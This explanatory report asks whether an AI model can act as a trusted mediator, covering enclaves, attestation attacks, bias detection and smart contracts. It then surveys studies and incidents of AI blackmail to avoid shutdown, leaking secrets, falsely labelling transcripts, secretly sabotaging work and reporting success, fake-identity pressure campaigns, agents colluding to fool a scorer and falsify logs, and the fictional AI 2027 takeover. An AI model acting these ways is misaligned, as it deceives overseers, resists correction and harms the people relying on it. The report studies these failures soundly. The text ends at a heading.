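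The designers assumed that all three organisations would follow the protocol, since two of them working together could have read every bid. The auction was also an easy case, because the servers only had to add, multiply and compare whole numbers. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts*, a later paper on the exchange, lists negotiation among the technology's other possible uses.

### When conversation can replace a mediator

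Game theorists have asked when parties can get the same result by talking among themselves as they would with a trusted mediator. They call this kind of conversation cheap talk, because it costs nothing and binds nobody. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, show that the answer depends on the number of parties, n, and on how many of them might cheat. Up to k parties may cheat together for their own gain, and up to t more may be malicious, meaning that nobody knows what they want. If n is greater than 3k + 3t, private conversation is enough. Smaller groups need more help. If the only risk is a single party that cheats for its own gain (k = 1 and t = 0), the conditions are:

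| Number of parties | What they need in addition to private conversation |
|---|---|
| Four or more | Nothing |
| Three | A way to punish a cheat, and knowledge of one another's payoffs |
| Two | Cryptography, and willingness to accept that cheating may still bring a tiny gain |

Most disputes have two sides, so most would need cryptography. A malicious party raises the number of parties required. With one malicious party and one selfish one, conversation alone is enough only for groups of seven or more. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) find in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* that when messages can arrive late, the minimum can rise by one for each selfish or malicious party, so four becomes five when there is one such party.

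The *Lower Bounds* paper concedes that its results partly move trust from an intermediary to other things. The parties have to rely on communication channels that nobody can intercept and, in small groups that may include a malicious member, on a trusted directory of cryptographic keys. Abraham and colleagues think people may find these easier to trust.

The mediator in these theorems only exchanges messages with the parties, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the mediator has to act for the firms, and conversation cannot replace that. The paper on asynchronous cheap talk also assumes that the mediator's work fits into a limited number of rounds and a circuit of limited depth. The sugar-beet auction easily meets that condition, but a mediator who listens to two managers argue about a late delivery and suggests a compromise would meet it only if the circuit were an entire language model.

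Such circuits exist, but they are very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a test in which LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) under multi-party computation. At that speed, a proposal of 300 tokens would take about 25 hours. Faster methods may arrive, but the parties would still be jointly computing the model's judgement, including any bias in it.

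### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and his co-authors at Google and Google DeepMind suggest using a language model for these open-ended tasks, with strict limits on its inputs and outputs. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree in advance on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The millionaires, for example, would prompt the model to identify the larger number. The inputs would be two whole numbers, and the environment would block any output other than "first" or "second".

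More complicated tasks work the same way. Several research groups could submit descriptions of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing with one another. A regulator could find out whether a company stores customers' data unsafely without seeing the company's code.

The environment must meet three requirements. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed and verifiable by the parties. And the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer chip that contains a publicly known model and can answer only with a number from 1 to 10. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprint, place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase the chip's memory.

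The design itself meets the first two requirements, but it assumes that the model is trustworthy. This means assuming that someone has checked the model for known weaknesses and backdoors, and that it is aligned with the parties' expectations. Shumailov and colleagues argue that their scheme still requires less trust than a human intermediary does, because the parties rely on limits built into the system instead of on someone's discretion. This is a good argument about secrecy, but it does not apply to the model's answer, which depends on the model's judgement.

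In January 2025 they described all three requirements as only partially achievable. Secure hardware was often too small. The graphics processors that run large models could not keep their memory confidential or guarantee that they retained nothing, so operators had to isolate them and switch them off between uses. Users can fully verify a system only if its operator discloses the code and the model, but anyone with a copy of the model can search in private for inputs that mislead it. In a mediation, a firm could test hundreds of versions of its statement on its own copy and submit the one that produced the best price.

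Shumailov and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether 1,000 small networks had been coloured so that no two neighbouring points shared a colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. Current models are far stronger, so the result is now of little use as a measure of capability. The lack of any mathematical guarantee is a more lasting problem. Shumailov and colleagues note that ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model has computed exactly what the parties meant.

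### What a secure enclave can prove

A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. It encrypts the memory the computation uses and lets outsiders check which program is running, which is called attestation. Large cloud companies already rent out enclaves, and *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on AI-mediated negotiation, calls this availability crucial. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protection now also covers the links between several graphics processors, so a model too large for one chip can run inside a single protected area.

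For attestation, the enclave calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip:

signature = Sign(Hash(program), nonce)

The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just supplied, which prevents the operator from reusing an old signature.

Duddu and He say that they are the first to build and test an environment of the kind Shumailov's group had proposed. Besides the program, their enclave signs hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), each private input, the prompt and the output. The two firms could therefore confirm that the agreed model had produced the proposed price from the agreed prompt and their own unaltered statements. This would make it much harder for a corrupt operator to swap in another model or add secret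 instructions. But the signature would be just as valid if the agreed model itself favoured suppliers.

An enclave does not control what the model reveals in its answers, so Duddu and He added three safeguards. They trained the model to withhold protected details even when an attacker disturbs its internal calculations. A second model checks every answer for leaks and rewrites the answer if it finds one. Every response also takes the same time to generate, because a long pause could reveal that the true answer was long.

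The tests used three models of seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards. In one test, several parties asked questions about a document that one of them wanted to keep partly secret. The table gives the share of answers that revealed a protected detail, word for word or in paraphrase. Attack prompts were optimised to extract the details, and indirect questions asked the model to describe them or spell them out.

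| Model | Attack prompts: enclave only | Attack prompts: all safeguards | Indirect questions: enclave only | Indirect questions: all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

The improvement is large, but the true leakage may be higher than measured. The protected details were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers found by an automatic tool, and Duddu and He point out that any detail the tool missed did not count as a leak. The same model, Qwen3-8B, looked for leaks during the test and judged afterwards whether a paraphrase had leaked anything, so it could have made the same mistake twice. The protected details also did not include negotiating limits, which would be harder to hide than phone numbers because a useful proposal has to depend on them.

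The safeguards add little delay to a mediation that lasts hours. The models took about two to three seconds to answer a question. Checking the answer added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it when necessary added another 29.4. Signing the proofs added less than 0.2 per cent, and in earlier benchmarks, running a model in an enclave added less than 7 per cent overhead. Accuracy on the document questions hardly changed, but gemma-2-9b's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a task of finding what several private lists had in common.

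Duddu and He designed their system to resist an untrusted server and curious or malicious parties. They did not consider a model with goals of its own, and they set aside attacks on the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) undermined attestation on current server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Manufacturers do not promise to prevent attacks by people with physical access to the machine, so users still have to trust the host. Physical security may not be enough either, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a basic secret from one generation of AMD processors through software alone.

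### What a sealed mediator could still do

Suppose the hardware works perfectly and the mediator can answer only with one of ten prices. A choice among ten options carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. It takes about 21 bits to specify a limit to the nearest dollar anywhere up to $2 million, so one answer cannot reveal the manufacturer's exact limit to the supplier. At most, it could reveal which tenth of the range the limit falls in. Seven answers would be enough to reveal the exact figure, so the parties also have to restrict how often they run the model. A written draft could carry far more hidden information. If each of 300 tokens could be any of 50,000, the draft could carry up to 4,700 bits, although natural sentences would carry much less.

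The cap on leakage does not control which permitted price the model chooses. Suppose the ten permitted prices are $200,000, $400,000 and so on up to $2 million. Two of these, $1.2 million and $1.4 million, lie between the firms' limits. A mediator that had promised to aim for the middle, $1.35 million, should choose $1.4 million. If it chooses $1.2 million, the manufacturer saves $200,000, even though the firms are using the agreed model, it kept no data and its answer was on the list. The monitor would find no leak. A longer list would allow fairer prices, but it would also let more information out and make smaller, less obvious biases possible.

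Sealing prevents many other abuses. A stateless model could not favour a supplier in return for being brought future disputes, because it could not remember the promise or check that the supplier had kept it. It could not collect secrets from thousands of disputes, blackmail anyone or copy itself to another machine. But a model needs no memory to act on a preference that training has built into its weights, and every sealed copy would share that preference.

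Enclaves could also allow some agreements that would otherwise never happen. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor who is afraid to describe an idea to an investor, who could use it without paying. In the model, AI agents for both sides negotiate inside an enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes how such a negotiation ends: the enclave releases the invention and the agreed terms together if there is a deal, and erases the messages if there is none. The 2025 model shows that this can remove the inventor's problem entirely. If the agents make mistakes, most of the benefit remains as long as there is a cap on what the investor's agent can spend and a minimum that the inventor's agent can accept.

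Such limits would help in the parts dispute too. The enclave could refuse any price below $1.1 million or above $1.6 million, so neither firm could end up worse off than it expected to be in court. The mediator would still decide how to divide the $500,000 in between.

### How many cases it takes to detect a bias

If the hardware cannot prevent a biased choice, statistics might reveal it. Suppose a mediator handles many similar claims. Fair settlements would average $150,000, with a standard deviation of $25,000 because the claims differ. The mediator adds $5,000 to each. The following calculations are this report's own. An investigator who knows the fair average, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias needs

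n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 25 / 5)² = 196

comparable cases, or about 200. The figure 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. If the investigator has to estimate the fair average from an honest mediator's cases, the number rises to about 400 from each mediator.

| Amount added to each settlement | Cases needed | Total moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 49 | $490,000 |
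| $5,000 | 196 | $980,000 |
| $2,000 | 1,225 | $2,450,000 |
| $1,000 | 4,900 | $4,900,000 |

If the mediator halves its bias, detecting the bias takes four times as many cases, so the mediator can move twice as much in total before detection.

A single firm rarely has 200 comparable disputes. With ten disputes, its chance of detecting a $5,000 bias would be about 10 per cent, not much higher than the 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest mediator. Firms could pool their results, but settlements are often confidential, and a firm may not want competitors to know what it paid.

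Multi-party computation could help here, even though it is too slow to run the mediator. An average requires only addition, which the Danish servers did easily. Two hundred firms could add up their settlements without revealing any individual settlement, if their agreements allowed it. Bogetoft and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which companies compare their performance without disclosing their data. The firms would still have to agree on which cases were comparable and what average would be fair.

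Auditors could also test a sealed model by giving it the same dispute twice with the parties' names swapped. If the model favours a particular firm by $5,000, the swap changes the price by $10,000. Using the same dispute for both runs removes most of the variation between disputes, so about ten pairs would give the same 80 per cent chance of detection if the difference between two runs otherwise has a standard deviation of $10,000. Attestation makes this test more valuable because the parties can verify that the model the auditors tested is the one handling their case.

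Swapping the parties' names, however, would not reveal a model that always favours suppliers. To detect that bias, auditors would need their own estimate of a fair price. A capable model might also recognise an invented dispute and treat it fairly.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

The mediator's rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to write as a short program. The firms could put this program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single operator can alter it. Such programs, called smart contracts, can hold deposits and pay them out automatically. Sun and colleagues call these systems decentralised commitment devices and recommend more research on using them in place of a single trusted mediator. Several of them work for organisations that build or invest in blockchain technology, so what they say about its weaknesses is more persuasive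 than their support for it.

One weakness is that an operator still decides the order of the network's transactions. It can see other people's trades in advance and place its own just before or after them, much as ITG's secret trading desk did. One way to prevent this is to process the trades inside an enclave, as Ethereum's BuilderNet does, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could break that protection and trade ahead of users without detection.

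The firms may also want to keep their terms off a public record. *zk-Agreements* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to confirm facts about an agreement without publishing it. But evaluating the private terms still requires reading them, and the scheme relies on an enclave for that step.

Proving that a whole language model ran correctly takes more computation. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs caused a 10 to 20 times slowdown in models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Most systems therefore let transactions go ahead and penalise violations afterwards. This fails when a single violation is worth more than the penalty, and one such exploit caused a loss of $20 million.

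A binding rule can also be unfair. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation, much as the biased mediator could in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Finally, a smart contract depends on the facts people give it. A program could have reduced the supplier's payment for each month the machine parts were late. But if the supplier claimed that the manufacturer had agreed to a later delivery date, the program could not have determined whether this was true. The firms would still have needed someone they both trusted to judge the claim.

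## What AI systems have done with access and trust

A sealed mediator could still favour one side because of a preference it learned in training. Since 2025, researchers and developers have published a good deal about how models behave when they have confidential information, influence over a result and people relying on them. None of these models was mediating a dispute. Most were office assistants, research assistants or agents in hacking tests, so applying the findings to a mediator requires further argument.

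### The blackmail study of 2025

*Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the best-known experiment, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was taking a more global direction, that an executive called Kyle would shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that shared the new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair.

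Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 runs. To separate the possible causes, Anthropic then removed either the conflict over goals or the threat of replacement. In the version without a threat, the temptation was a message from a supposed competitor that shared Alex's goal and wanted the company's confidential blueprints. The table gives results for six of the models.

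| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In control runs, where models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once. Having a secret to exploit was therefore not enough by itself. A threat was not necessary either. GPT-4.1 almost always leaked the blueprints when its goal differed from the company's, though it never used blackmail merely to avoid replacement.

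Anthropic also tested instructions forbidding the behaviour. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In a version that included both the threat and the conflict, an instruction not to disclose confidential information to outsiders reduced leaks only from 96 to 75 per cent. Anyone running a mediation service would give its AI a similar instruction about the parties' secrets, and on this evidence it would have been weak protection with a 2025 model.

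The scenario can be criticised as contrived, and Anthropic makes most of that criticism itself. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable, which ruled out the honest alternatives. They also mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together, so a model might have treated the affair as a story detail it was meant to use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

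In 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This weakens the criticism that the models recognised a test and played along, since they should then have misbehaved more when they said it was a test. It does not rule the criticism out, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

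### Newer models on the same test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a longer account of the same work, traces the problem mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. Faced with Alex's inbox, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The critics therefore had a point about the dramatic set-up, but real mediation could involve similar conditions. A mediation company might well give its AI a name of its own, and a bitter dispute has plenty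 of drama.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the AI was resisting, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice.

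They warn that training on scenarios like the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on these scenarios, so the later models' perfect scores are better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's. Even so, the test has been public since June 2025, and the later models' training data may have included descriptions of it. A score of zero on blackmail is also weak evidence about quieter ways of abusing a secret, which need other tests.

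In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 14 newer models from six developers. Another AI simulated each workplace, and a third judged the transcripts. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to some of the models, so the rates they report show that a behaviour recurs but can't be used to rank the models or predict how often it would occur in ordinary work.

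### What models did with private information

In one of their scenarios, a fictional founder called Marcus is closing his company and asks an AI agent on his laptop to tell the investors that $180,000 is left to share among them. The files show that he has also paid himself $35,000, and that the lawyer handling the distribution has told him not to announce any figure until she approves it.

In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, found stronger evidence of what Marcus had done, and passed facts from his files to the lawyer. He told it to stop taking actions. Later, while he was away, it wrote to the investors and warned them not to rely on the notice.

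Many people would sympathise with the model. But if the supplier in the parts dispute privately admitted to backdating a delivery note, a mediator that behaved as GPT-5.5 did might tell the manufacturer, and no sensible party would confide in it again. Lynch and colleagues think the safer response is to refuse further help, since a model that acts alone may have misjudged the facts. It would also be hard to tell a party in advance which admissions the mediator would consider serious enough to pass on.

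In other runs, models collected secrets for users. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched an ex-wife's synchronised files to build a dossier for a divorce settlement, then removed traces of this. In another scenario, it found a confidential personnel file that a user could use to blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. These models were serving a dishonest user and had no hidden goal, so the cases are more relevant to corrupt operators than to misaligned mediators. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour occurred.

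AI agents have also leaked private information in real use. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images provided by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. Engadget does not report why the agents did this. If they did not understand that the images would become public, this was an error rather than misalignment, but leaking a confidential document by mistake would harm its owner as much as leaking it deliberately.

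### Slanted verdicts and misleading drafts

A mediator influences the terms partly by assessing the evidence, for example by telling a firm that its case is weak. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a model's interest in the consequences would change its assessment. Of their experiments, this one most closely resembles the situation of a mediator with an undisclosed interest.

Researchers asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to maintain a system for watching citizens. The judge only had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the judge also learned that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave this way. An honest answer would therefore discourage refusals that the judge might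 approve of.

With 90 judgements per condition, two of the Claude models gave the wrong label at these rates:

| What the judge was told | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label will discourage such refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label will discourage such refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a strict definition of each label | 6.7% | 6.7% |
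| As in the first row, with the option of declining to judge | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts were the same throughout, so the difference between the first two rows must come from what the judges expected to happen next. In some of their reasoning, the models wrote that Sonnet had refused and then chose the false label to protect the behaviour. Models from other developers did this much less often (11.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the standard version). But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and searched less thoroughly for causes that might lead the other models to do the same.

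The strict definition removed most of the false labels, because the judges could no longer count refusing a bad order as following a higher rule. Under it, Mythos Preview often gave no usable label, usually because it refused the task. That would be acceptable in a mediator, who can always withdraw. But whether a model followed an instruction has a right answer, while assessing the strength of a supplier's case leaves room for judgement. If Claude Opus 4.8 disapproved of the manufacturer, nobody could write a definition strict enough to rule out a slightly pessimistic view of the manufacturer's chances in court.

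In another run of the Marcus scenario, GPT-5.5 left the $35,000 out of a draft reply to an investor who had asked why the figure was so low. Marcus wanted a short, friendly reply that avoided details, and GPT-5.5 wrote one that attributed the gap to ordinary closing costs. The mediator that left out the manufacturer's letter misled the supplier in the same way. In the Marcus run, GPT-5.5 then replaced the entry for the payment in the company's list of assets, but refused to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved it.

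In 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 altered company records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Marcus had asked for these changes, so the models were not pursuing goals of their own. But the results suggest that a dishonest mediation company could easily find a model that would draft for it, and that the choice of model matters a great deal.

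### False reports and false supporters

People who rely on an agent usually learn what it did from the agent's own report. Lynch and colleagues tested this situation with a fictional research project at an AI company. The agent had objected to a planned change to a model because it thought the change would harm the model's welfare. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, then secretly made the change ineffective, let the work run overnight and reported success.

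Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid a much smaller intervention once. Ten other models hid nothing in a combined 200 runs, although they often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs, for example by putting the work on hold and telling the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it did so.

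A mediator that drafts agreements would have a similar opportunity. If the two firms agreed to keep the cause of the delay secret and the model thought the public ought to know, it could word the confidentiality clause so loosely that no court would enforce it, then report that it had drafted what they wanted. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro confessed when the project lead asked whether its summary had left out any changes. Asking specific questions before signing would therefore be an easy precaution, though one confession doesn't show that a model would always answer truthfully.

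In July 2026 an agent tried to deceive real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

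In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, created several false identities, and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change. When another user identified the code as malicious, the agent claimed that it had been included by accident. The agent also arranged more fake endorsements and, The Record reports, timed them to look like independent feedback. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

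AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look impossible to complete the task without breaking the rules, although an agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI could not determine whether the agents understood that the people were real. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one sustained effort, so they are not 17 independent pieces of evidence.

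A mediator would have less need for false identities, because the parties already believe it. But parties often ask for an outside opinion, such as a valuation of damaged goods or a list of comparable settlements. If an AI mediator supplied both the proposal and the apparently independent support for it, it would be doing what this agent attempted, but with people more inclined to believe it.

### Agents that worked together

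Earlier that month, OpenAI had begun a larger hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities and risks, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

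The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Some gathered information for the rest, accepting that they would probably fail their own task as a result. Most were running on an unreleased internal model. Redwood Research (2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol; one of its researchers worked on the investigation.

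The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not the human staff. Still, an investigator can rely less on an operator's record of a mediation if the AI can alter it. A mediator with permission to run programs and manage files might be able to do this, while one that can only read and write messages would have no obvious way to.

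METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Elsewhere, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

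For mediation, cooperation between copies of a model may matter more than hacking. Two firms might each be in several disputes at once, all handled by copies of the same model. If those copies could exchange messages, a settlement limit that a firm disclosed in one dispute could influence the proposal in another. Isolating the copies from each other would prevent this.

### How much a developer's own tests can tell us

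Developers sometimes find such problems before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while encouraging it to push through obstacles.

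The press reports don't include rates, so it is unclear how common the problem is. It would be a serious fault in a mediator that carries messages between parties in separate rooms, since neither side could easily check whether the mediator had delivered an offer.

Anthropic's published assessments are more reassuring. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes no new concerning alignment properties and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic also considers the risk higher than for the models it released before Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, without claiming that the model is unsafe. Such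 a rating does not measure how fairly a model would mediate between two firms, since a model could pose very little risk of a disaster and still favour suppliers.

Small samples are a further reason for caution. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs of a test could still misbehave up to 14 per cent of the time in that situation, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. The rate should be much lower in ordinary disputes than in scenarios built to provoke failure, but a widely used mediator would handle thousands of ordinary disputes.

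### Would a mediator behave this way?

The evidence is strongest for fairly mild kinds of misalignment. Models have broken rules to finish a task, replaced an instruction with their own moral judgement and given false accounts of what they had done. None of these cases comes close to the more ambitious behaviour that the general argument about power-seeking predicts, such as a mediator behaving well for years to build up influence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned together for several days, but their goal was to get a passing score.

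Mediation also lacks some of the conditions that encouraged the behaviour. The mediator is not threatened with imminent deletion, and an AI that can only talk and draft documents cannot attack a company's servers. But the parties would give it their secrets freely, whereas most of the agents in these incidents had to search for what they wanted. The incidents also became known because they left traces, such as an email, suspicious code or unusual network traffic. A slightly slanted proposal leaves no comparable trace, so a lack of reported incidents in mediation would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

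The most worrying similarity is impossible tasks. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose task had no legitimate solution, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. Mediators often face impossible tasks too. If the supplier needs at least $1.1 million and the manufacturer will pay no more than $1 million, no price is acceptable to both, and an honest mediator should tell them so. A model trained or paid to produce settlements could succeed only by changing what one side believes, for instance by exaggerating the weakness of that side's case. Researchers could test this by giving AI mediators disputes with no acceptable settlement and counting how often the mediators report failure and how often both sides sign anyway.

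## A mediator between rival states in the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known example of AI systems gaining lasting power through an agreement between other parties is fictional. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people. In its "race" ending, the United States and China sign a peace treaty that their AI systems have designed to benefit the AIs.

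*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show how a treaty might go wrong but isn't evidence of how likely that is. Its introduction says that the story aims for accuracy but depicts only one of many possible futures, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than described.

### The treaty in the race ending

By late 2027 in the story, the leading American company, OpenBrain, depends on a misaligned AI called Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of the misalignment, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

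Agent-5 soon advises most senior officials in the US government, and many of them talk to it for hours every day. It also acts as a go-between, telling one politician what a senator wants and suggesting a trade of favours that suits Agent-5.

In 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries build up huge arsenals.

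By 2029 both governments want to end the arms race, and they agree to do so after long debates in which their AIs assist them. The AIs propose the agreement's central clause, which replaces both systems with a shared successor called Consensus-1. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch each country replace its chips.

The treaty is a compromise between the two governments' AIs, which did not want to fight each other. Each government, however, believes that its own AI has served it well and that Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish. Consensus-1 inherits goals from both AIs and has no rival. It waits while people's trust in it grows, gets permission to build factories almost everywhere, and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

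Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 each advise one government. Consensus-1 is there to keep the peace, and appears only after the AIs have made their own bargain. None of them is a mediator that both sides chose, but the two advisers are secretly working together, so they jointly have a mediator's three privileges: they know what both sides want, they shape the terms, and both sides trust their advice. They also make the treaty more attractive by making the alternative worse, much as the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma could take more from a firm that expected to do badly alone.

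### The decoy treaty

The "slowdown" ending describes such a bargain in more detail. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, which does what its American supervisors want. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. It secretly contacts Safer-4, perhaps through hints in public documents that only another AI would understand, and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space.

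The two AIs then write a "decoy" treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce this treaty and, secretly, the AIs' own deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy. The AIs don't need to find every chip in the world, because once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

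American diplomats had warned their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned, and offered to prove it if allowed to examine the model. The Chinese suspected a trick and refused. They agreed to run some tests themselves, but ran them in data centres where DeepCent-2 may have controlled security, and the results wrongly indicated that it was aligned.

Both endings assume AI systems far more capable than people, and at least one that has hidden its goals from its government. They also assume governments let these systems design their own replacement and help check it. As with a secure enclave, the monitors can confirm that a chip runs Consensus-1 but not what Consensus-1's goals are.

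### From mediation to power in five steps

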